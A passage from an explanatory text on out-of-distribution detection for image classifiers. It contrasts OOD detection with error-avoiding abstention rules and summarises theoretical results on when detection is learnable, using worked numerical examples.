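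This score is a poor OOD detector, because only 40 of its 180 alarms are for OOD inputs. But 140 of the alarms prevent a wrong answer, and the error rate on accepted inputs falls from 27% to 17%. Preventing wrong answers is a realistic use for output scores, which were the best at finding misclassified inputs in *A Systematic Analysis*. The danger that Li and colleagues describe remains, since 60 OOD inputs still get a wrong label, and those may be the ones the classifier is most confident about.

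Paplhám and colleagues (July 2026) cite Li and colleagues and agree that OOD detection and a classifier's uncertainty are different things, but they do not conclude that uncertainty is the wrong thing to estimate. They think researchers should state which decision the estimate is for and test the estimate on that decision.

They prove what the best score looks like when a system has to limit its errors. Let A(x) be the loss that even the best possible predictor would have on an input, and E(x) the additional loss of the actual model, which they call the regret. If a system wants to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both its average loss and its average regret within set limits, it should withhold its answer when

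(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x)

is above a threshold, where λ lies between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the limits. With λ = 1/2, the rule uses the total expected loss. With λ = 1, it considers only the regret.

Suppose an ambiguous photograph has A = 0.5 and E = 0, and a clear but unusual one has A = 0.05 and E = 0.35. With λ = 1/2, their values are 0.25 and 0.20, so the system should withhold the ambiguous photograph first. With λ = 1, their values are 0 and 0.35, so it should withhold the unusual one first. The rule does not depend on how probable the photographs are under an ID or OOD distribution. Flagging an ambiguous ID photograph can therefore be the right decision for a system that has to avoid errors, even though the test by Li and colleagues counts it as a failure.

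Paplhám and colleagues found only a weak link on CIFAR-10 between success at OOD detection and success at finding avoidable errors, but the link was stronger on a set of faces labelled with apparent ages. The rank correlation on the faces was 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD inputs, compared with a median of 0.21 on five other image collections. They calculated regret only for ID images with several human labels, so the study does not show how well these methods limit errors when a system also receives new classes. The best score for that combined task depends on both the expected loss and the density ratio.

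Some users need to know specifically whether an input is new. A biologist looking for unknown species, for example, gains nothing from alarms about blurred pictures of known ones. The criticism by Li and colleagues applies fully to such uses.

### When detection is possible in theory

Li and colleagues want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Because that probability depends on the unknown p_OOD, every detector built from ID data alone relies on some assumption about OOD inputs. A distance score, for example, relies on the assumption that the features of OOD inputs lie away from those of the training data.

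*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines which assumptions are enough to make out-of-distribution detection learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version that also covers AUROC. This is not the group behind kernel PCA.

In this set-up, a learning algorithm receives labelled ID examples but no OOD examples, and must produce a rule that either assigns each input to a known class or flags it as OOD. Detection is learnable if the rule's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration and for every possible share of OOD inputs.

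Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions makes this impossible under mild conditions. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting everything in the overlap causes errors on 5% of all inputs, while flagging everything there causes errors on 45%. If 90% of inputs are OOD, the two error rates are swapped. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to distinguish the cases. Whatever part of the overlap an algorithm accepts, in at least one of the two cases its error rate will be at least 20 percentage points above the best possible.

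Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even when no input can be both ID and OOD. Their proof covers families of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family can fit. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but in OOD detection the training data do not show whether a gap between examples belongs to the ID distribution or to some OOD distribution.

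They also prove positive results, including that detection is learnable for separate distributions and rules based on fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. The theorem does not guarantee good detection from a training set of realistic size.

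Another result is that, if there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best performance both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might occur with it. Fang and colleagues take their results to mean that detection can work for images that differ clearly from the ID data in content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

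*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by also considering non-uniform learnability, a looser definition in which the number of examples needed may differ from one distribution to another. Separate distributions are still not enough, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance from every possible ID input, or if the distributions are separate and either the ID or the OOD density varies smoothly.

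One learning procedure accepts an input only if no combination of distributions consistent with the training examples would make it OOD. If the minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs is known, the procedure accepts every input within that distance of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the ID region. If that region has a limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough to make false alarms rare for any ID distribution.

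The number of examples needed can be enormous. If the gap is 1, ten examples are enough to cover a line of length 10, with one in each interval of length 1. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10 contains ten billion cubes with sides of 1. A network's features may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although real data usually occupy only a small part of that space.

These results show that measuring whether features are unusual is a sound way to detect new classes when those classes are well separated from the training data in feature space. The classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did not separate dogs well from cats, so the guarantee does not apply to it. A developer cannot check for this separation with ID data alone, because it depends on where the OOD inputs lie.
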